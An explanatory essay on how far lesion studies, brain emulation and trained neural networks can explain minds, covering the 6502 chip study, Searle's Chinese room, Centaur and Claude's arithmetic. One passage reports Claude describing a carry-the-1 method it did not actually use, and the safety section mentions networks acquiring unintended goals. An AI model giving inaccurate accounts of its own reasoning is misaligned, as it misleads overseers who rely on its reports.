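Nobody has a copied brain to study, but engineers have copied a computer chip, the MOS 6502. The 1975 chip ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's games console. A group called Visual6502 removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon and mapped the connections of 3,510 transistors. Their simulation calculates the voltage on every wire and can run the original games.

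Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used this simulation to test the methods of neuroscience. They treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They already knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next one. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, small stores for numbers in use.

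In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by jamming it on, and checked whether each of three games could still draw its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest made no difference. Someone who interpreted these results the way lesion studies of the brain are interpreted might conclude that some of the 186 were specific to Donkey Kong, one of the games.

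Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because each transistor does a small part of a general job, such as addition. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that produces a total above 127 during startup. A fault in the part of the adder that handles the 128s digit could then stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two running, even though that part isn't specific to Donkey Kong.

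Neuroscientists also look for what makes a neuron fire, which they call its tuning. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared the count with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. The transistors' activity and the brightness probably both changed as the game moved between stages.

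The connectivity analyses did a little better. An algorithm that finds cell types in a connectome sorted the transistors around three registers into groups, some of which matched real jobs, such as storing a bit or inverting a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how it runs a program. A second analysis used *Granger causality*, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's activity. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

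Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those are real features of the chip, but someone could know about both and still not know that it fetches and carries out instructions.

The methods failed to show how the chip works largely because they related its parts to whole games. A game uses nearly everything the chip can do, so a change in the game is poor evidence of what any one part does. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. If it had run a program that only added numbers, for example, breaking the adder would have produced wrong totals.

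### Would better methods have worked?

When Jonas presented the experiment at an MIT workshop, some of the audience said they had thought of doing the same thing years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports the main objections from Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute. Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and their connections change as they learn. A chip can run any number of programs, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware".

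The last difference matters most. A region of the brain that has spent a lifetime recognising faces may be specialised for faces in a way that no transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against studies of specialised brain regions. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that complete data alone will explain a system, because most of the other differences make the chip easier to understand than a brain. The chip has far fewer parts, all of one type, and they do the same thing every time.

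In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) complain that the chip's "behaviour" was just ten seconds of each game with nobody playing. They don't think a recording of a full game would have been enough either. They think an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the play, including how objects move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask what the chip must do to produce it.

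Better lesion methods exist. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) studied a network of 19 artificial neurons that had learned to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. The most damaging single cut was to a connection from one neuron back to itself, yet removing that whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, did almost no harm.

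The neuron's output meant "do nothing", and the loop inhibited it. Without the loop, an input from another neuron overexcited it and the network froze. Cutting that input as well allowed the network to play again. Cutting one connection at a time could not reveal this, because cutting the input alone made no difference. In round numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Inhibiting loop | Exciting input | Score |
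|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 300 |
| cut | intact | 100 |
| intact | cut | 300 |
| cut | cut | 300 |

Fakhar and Hilgetag measured each part's contribution by its *Shapley value*, the average difference the part makes when added to different combinations of the others. In the table, the loop adds 200 points if the input is intact and nothing if it is cut, so the loop's value is 100. The input adds nothing if the loop is intact and subtracts 200 points if it is cut, so the input's value is −100.

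This is a clear improvement, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. There are 524,288 ways to remove some, all or none of 19 neurons. For the chip's 3,510 transistors, the number has more than a thousand digits, so researchers can only test a sample. The values also don't show what a part does. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to watch the neurons' activity to discover why the loop mattered.

Engineers who check chips for counterfeits or hidden malicious circuits have made more progress. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026), a survey of 187 publications, describes methods that start with a list of a chip's logic gates and connections and work out which gates belong together. For example, the bits of a single number can be grouped because they usually share control signals and connect to the same neighbouring registers. *LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) also used the position of each storage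 cell on the chip. Across nine designs, its groupings matched the true registers with an average score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

So a wiring map can reveal much more than Jonas and Kording found in it. But according to Karadağ and colleagues, experts still have to work out by hand what the recovered algorithm is for. The engineers also already knew that chips contain registers and adders, and what these tend to look like. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for the brain. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that we don't know what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

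### Feathers and flight

Marr made the same point about studying bird flight through feathers alone. Feathers are clearly involved in flight, but bats fly without them, and birds can glide without flapping. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone with only an ostrich feather would guess that flight exists. We need to know about lift and drag to understand why a wing feather is shaped as it is.

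Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. A working copy of the brain would let its builders study the whole system in action. They could change one part at a time, see what happens and perhaps work out some of the principles by which the brain works. Marr's argument shows only that they would still have to do this work after finishing the copy. The copy would also be as complicated as the original, which makes it the most severe case of Bonini's paradox, that a model becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete.

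Doctors can know a cause of a symptom and how to treat it without being able to explain it fully. Patients with Parkinson's disease move slowly because cells that supply dopamine have died, and drugs that raise dopamine partly restore their speed for a while. But this does not explain why losing dopamine should make people slow rather than, say, clumsy. Krakauer and colleagues credit a better answer to experiments on how patients move, which suggested that patients could still move fast but had lost some of their unconscious motivation to make the effort. Later experiments on mice found cells whose activity varied with the vigour of movement, and suppressing those cells made movements less vigorous.

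A copied brain would make some repairs even easier. If a computer fault damaged the copied woman's memory, her builders could restore yesterday's version without knowing what had gone wrong. But restoring an earlier version could not cure her fear of dogs, because every saved version would have it too.

### Searle's water pipes

Most of the people who built symbolic models in the 1970s thought they could explain the mind without studying the brain. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the Berkeley philosopher John Searle attacked the stronger claim that a suitable program would literally understand things. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook. When people pass him questions in Chinese, he matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back other characters. His answers are as good as a native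 speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand Chinese.

Critics at Berkeley and MIT replied that Searle had picked the wrong program. Suppose a program instead simulated every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she read and answered the questions. If we deny that this program understands Chinese, they asked, don't we also have to deny that she does?

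Searle thought this *brain simulator reply* was odd coming from believers in AI. They had said that the mind is to the brain as a program is to a computer, so they should be able to study the mind without studying the brain. If AI required knowing how the brain works, he wrote, "we wouldn't bother with AI".

This criticism is fair when applied to anyone who promised to explain the mind without neuroscience and then relied on a simulated brain to do it. It is weaker against someone who only wants to build a mind. That person could believe the mind is a program and still copy the brain because nobody has found the program, just as an emulator can run old software that nobody has studied.

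Searle's second answer was that simulating the neurons would not produce understanding. He replaced the rulebook with a system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man in the room looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" an answer in Chinese comes out. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together do. To anyone who insisted that they did, he replied that the man could memorise the whole system and work it in his imagination. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

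Searle accepted that an artificial nervous system could think if it duplicated the relevant causes, and in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) he allowed that a thinking machine might be made of silicon chips. But he did not say which properties of neurons produce understanding, so the builders of a copy can't use his argument to work out what they have left out.

The water-pipe argument is also weaker than it looks. In the story, one man does the work of hundreds of trillions of synapses, which nobody could do in a lifetime, and we are asked to judge whether the system understands Chinese by whether he does. But a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. Even if the man memorised the whole system, and his head contained everything needed to hold a conversation he couldn't follow, it isn't obvious that his ignorance would settle whether something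 else in his head understood it.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Searle's opponents here are mostly *functionalists*, who think a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains. Their best argument against him uses Pylyshyn's story of surgeons who replace neurons with chips that send the same signals. If the surgeons did this to the Chinese woman, one neuron at a time, until she had none left, her behaviour would never change.

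She still speaks Mandarin and insists that she understands it. If she doesn't, she must have stopped understanding it at some point. It is hard to believe that one neuron out of 86 billion made the difference. But if her understanding faded gradually, she kept saying throughout that nothing had changed.

Searle accepted that this could happen. A mailing-list discussion, *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*, quotes his description of a patient whose visual cortex is being replaced with chips. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

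The patient's horror is a problem for this description. His remaining neurons receive exactly the signals they would have received from a healthy visual cortex, so their activity is the same as it would be if he weren't going blind. If he is horrified, his horror doesn't depend on what his neurons are doing, which is a strange conclusion for Searle, who thought that brains cause minds. Searle could avoid this conclusion by saying that the patient's sight fades without his noticing. That is consistent, but it is hard to imagine what it would be like to lose your sight and still sincerely believe that you can see.

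The argument assumes that only a neuron's signals matter, which Schulman disputes. It also ends with a brain made of chips, and Searle could accept that chips think while denying that a program does. To reach a simulated brain, the surgeons would then have to replace groups of chips with a computer that calculates the same signals. A functionalist can ask again at which step the understanding disappeared.

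The copy would not settle whether it understands, because Searle and the functionalists predict the same behaviour from it. If asked in Mandarin whether it understands, it will say yes, as the woman would.

### Experiments on a copy

A copy would still be a valuable scientific instrument. Researchers could pause it, record every neuron, damage any part, then restore the saved version and damage a different part. Animal experiments allow very little of this, and their results can be hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a zebra finch stops singing when researchers suddenly silence one region of its brain, but soon recovers its song if they permanently destroy that region. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits that can work without the region. In a copy, researchers could watch that disturbance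 spread from neuron to neuron.

Damage experiments are most useful when rival explanations predict different results. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might maintain the plan alone or need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can hold the plan and use it to restore the other. With a copy, researchers could also cut only the connections between the two sides and check that the silenced side no longer recovered.

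Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out another advantage of complete access. Neuroscientists often attribute a puzzling result to a chemical or a brain region they did not record. With complete access, they can't do this, so if they still can't explain the result, their analysis must be at fault.

The way owls locate sounds shows what kind of theory such work might produce. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to neurons that fire only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear a tenth of a millisecond early, the signals will meet at a neuron whose path from the left ear takes a tenth of a millisecond longer than its path from the right. Which neuron fires therefore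 indicates where the sound came from. Later experiments largely confirmed this in barn owls.

This theory is far shorter than a list of the owl's neurons, and it predicts the results of experiments nobody has tried. If researchers slowed one of the paths in a copied owl, the copy should misjudge directions by an amount they could calculate beforehand. But Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have found the theory by recording neurons without first asking how an animal could use the delay between its ears.

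Researchers would therefore still need to study natural behaviour. Weakly electric fish, for example, find prey by sensing distortions in their own electric field. For years, experimenters distorted the field across the whole fish, which the fish treats as a signal from another fish. When they instead distorted only a small patch, as prey do, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that handles the two kinds of signal differently. A perfect copy of the fish would not have helped them while they were giving it the wrong signals.

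They would also need evidence from outside the copy. Gerbils locate sounds too, but by a different method from owls, so a theory of one animal may not apply to another. A mechanism might even be a product of the copying process, like the extra synapses that substitute for a missing electrical connection in one of the fly models. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a mechanism inside an artificial network trained on scientific data is only a hypothesis about the world until independent experiments support it.

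The uncertainty about understanding also makes experiments on the copy ethically risky. If the functionalists are right, researchers who showed the copied woman a thousand dogs to study her fear would be frightening someone each time.

### Changing a mind by trial and error

Suppose the builders want to remove that fear but still don't know how it works. They could try thousands of small changes to the copy and keep one that lets it pat the terrier. That change might have removed only the fear of dogs, or it might also have removed the fear of traffic, the memory of being bitten, or the ability to tell a terrier from a wolf.

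The builders can test for each of these if they think of it. Medicine often works this way, and a copy would allow far larger trials than any hospital could run. But a trial covers only the situations it includes. Jonas and Kording counted a transistor as unnecessary if each game could still draw its first picture without it. Some of these transistors might be essential when a player fires a shot, or in a program that nobody ran. Jonas and Kording also removed them one at a time, so removing two of these together might stop every game.

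An engineer who knows that a transistor is part of a chip's adder knows to check the chip's arithmetic before removing that transistor. Someone who can only copy a mind has no such guide to what a change might affect, so they can't alter the mind safely. The builders could undo a bad change by restoring a saved version, but only after somebody noticed the harm.

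## Trained neural networks as a third route

Much like the builders of that copied brain, the makers of the strongest AI systems of 2026 can run their systems, change them and test the results, but can explain only a little of what happens inside. They trained large artificial neural networks to predict human text, then trained them further on tasks such as writing programs and solving mathematical problems. They did this without measuring anyone's neurons or writing down a theory of thought. Rosenblatt correctly expected in 1962 that researchers could produce an ability without first working out its logical structure.

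### Neither a theory nor a copy

A language model runs on explicit rules for multiplying and adding numbers. But any information it has about goals, beliefs or how to carry the 1 in addition is in its weights, which are learned in training rather than written by programmers.

The units in such a model are also very unlike brain cells. Tomaso Poggio, who worked with Marr on vision, calls them "caricatures of biological neurons" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. An artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one real neuron. Back-propagation did not come directly from neuroscience, but engineers have borrowed some ideas from the brain. Many networks that recognise images detect edges first and larger shapes later, a simplified version of what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. Engineers copied only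 the arrangement of the layers and used training to set the weights.

The three routes divide the work differently:

| | Symbolic model | Brain-level copy | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the builders specify | Rules, memories and how rules compete | Equations for neurons and synapses | The layers, the training data and the goal of training |
| What they measure | People's answers, errors and reaction times | The wiring and activity of a nervous system | How far the network's output is from the desired one |
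| What the system learns | A few numbers, and sometimes new rules | Often the values nobody could measure | Nearly everything, in billions of weights |
| What the builders understand | Each rule, but less and less of how the rules interact | Cells and some circuits | The training method and fragments of the result |

### What training copies

Training on text teaches a network to copy people's behaviour. If the network continues "27 + 15 =" with "42", its error falls, whatever it did internally. People's writing also contains their mistakes, so a network can learn those too, which may be why language models share some of our reasoning errors. But writing usually shows the finished sum and not how the writer worked it out. As with the model trained on somebody's diary, many different mechanisms could have produced the same text.

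Training on tasks weakens even the resemblance in behaviour. If engineers reward a network only for working programs and correct answers, it gets no reward for making the mistakes a person would make. The network can therefore become less like us as it becomes more capable.

### Ability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) opens with some recent achievements of these systems. They have reached gold-medal standard at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, and contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Other trained networks beat the world's best players at Go and predict the shapes of almost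 all known proteins.

No symbolic model of the mind comes close to this range of abilities, and the best copy of a nervous system so far is of a fly's. If the goal is only to build AI that can do what people can do, trained neural networks are far ahead of the other two routes.

### Errors

Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 easy questions, in groups of four variants, to test how reliably the same systems answer them. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

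The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and all four variants, the same five averaged 86%, and the weakest model scored 19%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%) (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

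Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. But small error rates matter when a system has to take many steps by itself. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will finish a 23-step job without a mistake slightly less than half the time.

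Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A model that has misread a picture can reason about it for a long time without noticing the mistake. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found similarly limited gains when it let models work as agents, taking many steps on each of 387 visual puzzles. Models mistook one object, person or role for another in 181 cases without the agent software and 147 with it. The number of cases where they mistook an overlap in a flat picture for things lining up in depth hardly changed, from 102 to 101.

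People and models tend to misread different pictures. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared people with 11 strong models on questions about images. All 11 models correctly answered 18 questions that at least half the people got wrong. Of 518 questions that nearly everyone found easy, only 261 were answered correctly by all the models, but just two were missed by nine or more models. So the models made different mistakes from one another as well as from people.

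The contrast is sharper in *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether a viewer can combine scattered cues into a whole figure. On one kind of figure, the best model scored 88% and people averaged 71%. On another, the best model scored 18% and people averaged 89%. Only seven people took part, so their averages are rough, but a gap of 71 percentage points is too large for the small sample to explain. People also scored fairly evenly across the 12 kinds of figure, never averaging below 37%, while every model scored under 10% on at least half of them. Marr reasoned that different algorithms fail in different ways, so these results are good evidence that the models see by different means than people do.

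### Centaur, a network trained on psychology experiments

A network trained on enough human choices can be human-like in its errors as well as its successes. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each experiment in ordinary English, giving the instructions and then everything the person saw and did. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

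They kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained a small correction to each layer. If a layer turns 8,192 numbers into 8,192 others, its table of weights has about 67 million entries. The correction reduces the 8,192 inputs to eight numbers and expands those back to 8,192, which takes about 131,000 entries. The corrections added 0.15% to the size of the model, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

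To score a model, Binz and colleagues took the probability *p* that it gave to each choice a person actually made, and averaged −ln *p* over all the choices. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 on people whose data it had not seen, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. Converting the other scores in the same way gives this comparison:

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Existing cognitive model |
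|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story around the task (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of options (three instead of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. The second and third rows are more impressive than the first because they show that Centaur had learned something more general than the details of each experiment. In the third row, however, the cognitive model had to use settings fitted to the two-option task. The last row is weak evidence because the questions came from an American law school admission test, which normally gives five options per question, so an even guess would give each option 20%.

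Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people doing the carpet task or an abstract version of it. They predicted the scans better from Centaur's activity than from Llama's, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. This doesn't show that Centaur and the brain go through the same steps. Two systems that keep track of the same rewards will have related activity whatever they do with the information, just as the activity of some transistors in the chip Jonas and Kording studied varied with the brightness of a screen those transistors did not control.

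### Does Centaur choose as people do?

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person chooses left 50 times and then right 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the model generates its own choices, starting from left, it will choose left forever.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur for this fault. In one task, the first option was rewarded 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds switched after 50 turns. People usually switch options within several turns. When Centaur's only history was its own earlier choices, it shifted only weakly towards the second option, and in some runs it kept choosing the first to the end. Llama predicted people's choices less well than Centaur but switched more convincingly.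 In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made many more mistakes than people do when the hidden rule changed.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, with better results. In a task about when to explore an unfamiliar option, it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. In the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur behaved the same whether it had one choice left or six, whereas people explore more when they have more chances to use what they learn. Both results may be correct, because a player can match human scores without following a human strategy, but the strategy matters more for a model of the mind.

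In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed information Centaur should have needed to predict people's choices in four tasks, one of which was deciding which trees to plant in two gardens. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still predicted the original choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. A person given that order would have answered "J" every time. When they removed everything except the list of earlier choices, Centaur still predicted better than the cognitive models on two of the tasks.

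Some of these results are less damning than they sound, because the descriptions of each turn still revealed a lot about the task. People's choices also depend on their earlier ones, so a good model should use them. Centaur did significantly better with the proper instructions than without them, but it is clearly not following instructions as a participant would, which is a serious fault in a model meant to stand in for participants. Liu and Ding don't reject the general approach, but they think such models need testing on more unusual examples.

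### Prediction without a theory

Even if Centaur predicted behaviour perfectly, it might explain very little. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on cognitive architectures, describe it in *Not Even Wrong* as a step towards a "model of behavior *sans* cognition". ACT-R rules out some results in advance. For example, it could not easily accommodate memories that get stronger the longer they go unused. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could have learned that pattern as readily as the real one if it had been in the data. Roberts and Pashler had earlier criticised theories that could have fitted almost anything, and their criticism applies more strongly to Centaur than to any symbolic model.

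Their complaint about size is weaker. They calculate that the model has 7,000 adjustable numbers for every choice in the data, but training changed only the added 0.15%, or about ten per choice, and Centaur's best results came from people whose data was not used in training. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when experimenters make simple changes to a task.

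Centaur has been more useful for finding theories than as a theory itself. In one experiment that Binz and colleagues re-examined, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts recommended each. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate the hypothesis that people count the recommendations and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They turned this into a small program and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the program didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product that had fewer recommendations but was recommended by a more reliable expert.

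They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scoring methods. Suppose the best expert recommends product A, and the two least reliable recommend product B. The first method counts recommendations, so A gets 1 point and B gets 2. The second gives the four experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points in order of reliability, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.375. Someone who gives the two methods equal weight will still prefer B, by 1.19 to 1. Someone who gives the second method 70% of the weight will prefer A, because B's total falls to 0.86. The strict rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the weighted average 71.7 on a measure that penalises both bad predictions and extra adjustable numbers, so lower is better. The weighted average also fits on one line and can be read by a psychologist.

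*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) takes this further by using software agents to design experiments, run them on 25 simulated participants supplied by Centaur, and propose theories to explain the results. The theories were then tested in ten experiments with real people, and some of them held up. This is a sensible use of a model that predicts well but explains little, as long as experiments with people decide which theories to accept.

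### Is learning human-like thought from data impossible?

A more radical objection is that no amount of training could produce a human-like mind. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that creating human-like cognition is *intractable*, meaning roughly that the time needed grows too fast for any realistic computer as the problem gets bigger. They conclude that any AI built in the near future will be at best a decoy, which gives us a distorted picture of our own minds.

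Their proof concerns an ideal engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did. She must find a program of limited length that behaves suitably more often than chance. If 4 out of 100 possible actions would be suitable, random choice succeeds 4% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The proof then goes as follows:

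1. Imagine a set of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short program answers all of them correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.
2. Finding out which of these is true is a problem that complexity theorists already regard as intractable.
3. Suppose the engineer had an efficient method of learning human behaviour. We could give it these questions and answers instead. If it found a program that beat chance, we would know that the first case was true.
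4. An efficient method of learning human behaviour would therefore solve an intractable problem, so no such method exists.

In a published reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in the third step. A method that can learn human behaviour need not be able to learn every pattern, because human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. The proof, however, covers every pattern that a computer could efficiently generate, including ones designed to be unlearnable.

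Guerzhoy points out that if we replaced "human behaviour" with "brightness" throughout, the same proof would show that a computer can't learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below a fixed level. He compares the mistake to calling a particular puzzle hard because puzzles of that type can be hard.

The proof can't be repaired by pointing out that people can carry out any procedure, even an unlearnable one. For example, a person can encrypt a message with a secret random key. Neither a machine nor a person could learn to predict the result from examples without the key, so a machine's failure to do so wouldn't make it any less human-like.

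Guerzhoy's reply succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues showed that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. This leaves open whether some method can learn what people do, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that one can. Centaur and ordinary language models predict people better than chance, though no single success can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows. The warning about decoys doesn't depend on the theorem, however, and Centaur's critics give some reason to take it seriously.

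### How a language model adds

Builders can look inside a trained network far more easily than inside a brain, because they can read and change every number in it. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers used this access to find out how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

A single unit in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers first found patterns of activity that are easier to interpret, which they call *features*. One feature might be active for numbers ending in 6, and another for anything to do with Texas. The researchers then traced which features influence which others as the network produces an answer.

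"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths at the same time, without carrying a 1. One path estimates that the total is around 92, and the other works out that the last digit must be 5, so the answer has to be 95.

But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text in which people explain addition. Its method of adding developed separately, because training rewarded correct totals however the model reached them. In this small case, training copied the answer and explanation a schoolchild would give, but not the method a schoolchild would use.

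The researchers also tested some of their interpretations by intervening on the model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is builder's understanding, because they correctly predicted what a change would do.

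They have very little of it so far. By their own account, the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short questions, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The builder of the production-rule model found her missing carry in minutes. The question 36 + 59 is also convenient to study because we know the right answer and can guess what the useful parts might be, whereas nobody has a similar list of parts for judging whether an apology is sincere.

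### Networks that write symbols

Builders who don't understand a network can still check its output if they have it write in a language with exact rules. The trained network proposes a program or a proof, and an ordinary symbolic program tests it. The language models that search for short programs to predict people's choices work this way.

Proofs are the strongest case. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a fairly small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by permitted rules, whether the step came from a professor or from a network that nobody can explain. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

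Reading those 17 million lines at one line a second, without sleep, would take more than six months. The checker establishes that the theorem is true, but it can't help anyone understand why. A second version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), has only 76,000 lines and would take about 21 hours to read at the same pace. As with the programs that predict people's choices, shortening the result did more for human understanding than verifying it.

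These hybrids use symbols in a way that Newell and Simon did not expect. The network does the searching, which they thought was central to intelligence, and the symbolic system checks its results. But this works only where somebody can state exactly what counts as correct. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, and a test can confirm that a program sorts a list. Nobody has written such a standard for most of everyday common sense, and Cyc's forty years of attempts suggest that nobody will soon.

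### Does brain copying still matter for AI?

Some people concerned with AI safety are interested in copying brains, even though it looks like an unnecessarily slow way to build AI given how much trained networks can already do. A trained network may acquire goals that its makers neither intended nor noticed, whereas a faithful copy of a kind person would have that person's values from the start. People would also know roughly what to expect from the copy, and many such copies could work on AI safety, as Byrnes imagined.

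The main difficulty with this hope is timing. Even Schons's optimistic estimate puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, and most people who have compared the two expect AI with general human abilities well before that. Such AI could speed up the copying, for instance by proofreading wiring maps. But preparing brain tissue chemically would still take weeks, and trials on mice would still be necessary. Scanning one human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and more than a thousand laboratory staff. Allowing for mistakes, the whole job would probably take more than a year after advanced AI arrived, and by then people might already have made the most important decisions about that AI.

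The first copies would also need a lot of hardware. Running one human brain at natural speed might take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, mainly because the state of every synapse has to stay in memory. According to one forecast, the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027. 1% of them could run about 50 people, or far more language models.

A brain copy would have to be very accurate to keep the person's values. Without the missing rules for how synapses change, it might behave sensibly for only seconds or minutes. Drugs that slightly alter the chemistry behind those changes can affect a person's mood or stop them from remembering an evening. If its makers chose to copy a kind person but got the rules slightly wrong, the copy might start out kind and gradually develop a different character.

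Some critics go further and argue that trying to copy a brain would make things worse, because partial success would be more dangerous than none. Long before anyone could run a whole brain, the project would have discovered how certain neurons learn, or how a patch of cortex solves some problem. If such a discovery were powerful, AI companies would use it in their own systems, which would gain the ability without the human values. Filling the gaps in a copy by training, as several of the fly models do, has a similar effect, because training finds parameter values that work, and these may not be the ones that made the original human.

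How much this should worry us depends on whether discoveries in neuroscience can still improve AI. They have in the past, as Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats show. But recent progress came mostly from larger networks and more training, and one rough estimate is that spending $100 million on brain emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. If that is right, the danger from half-finished copies is small. It would be greater if somebody discovered how the brain learns so much from so few examples, since trained networks still need far more text than any child hears. A wiring map by itself reveals little about how the brain does this, so mapping is probably the safest part of the work to do first.
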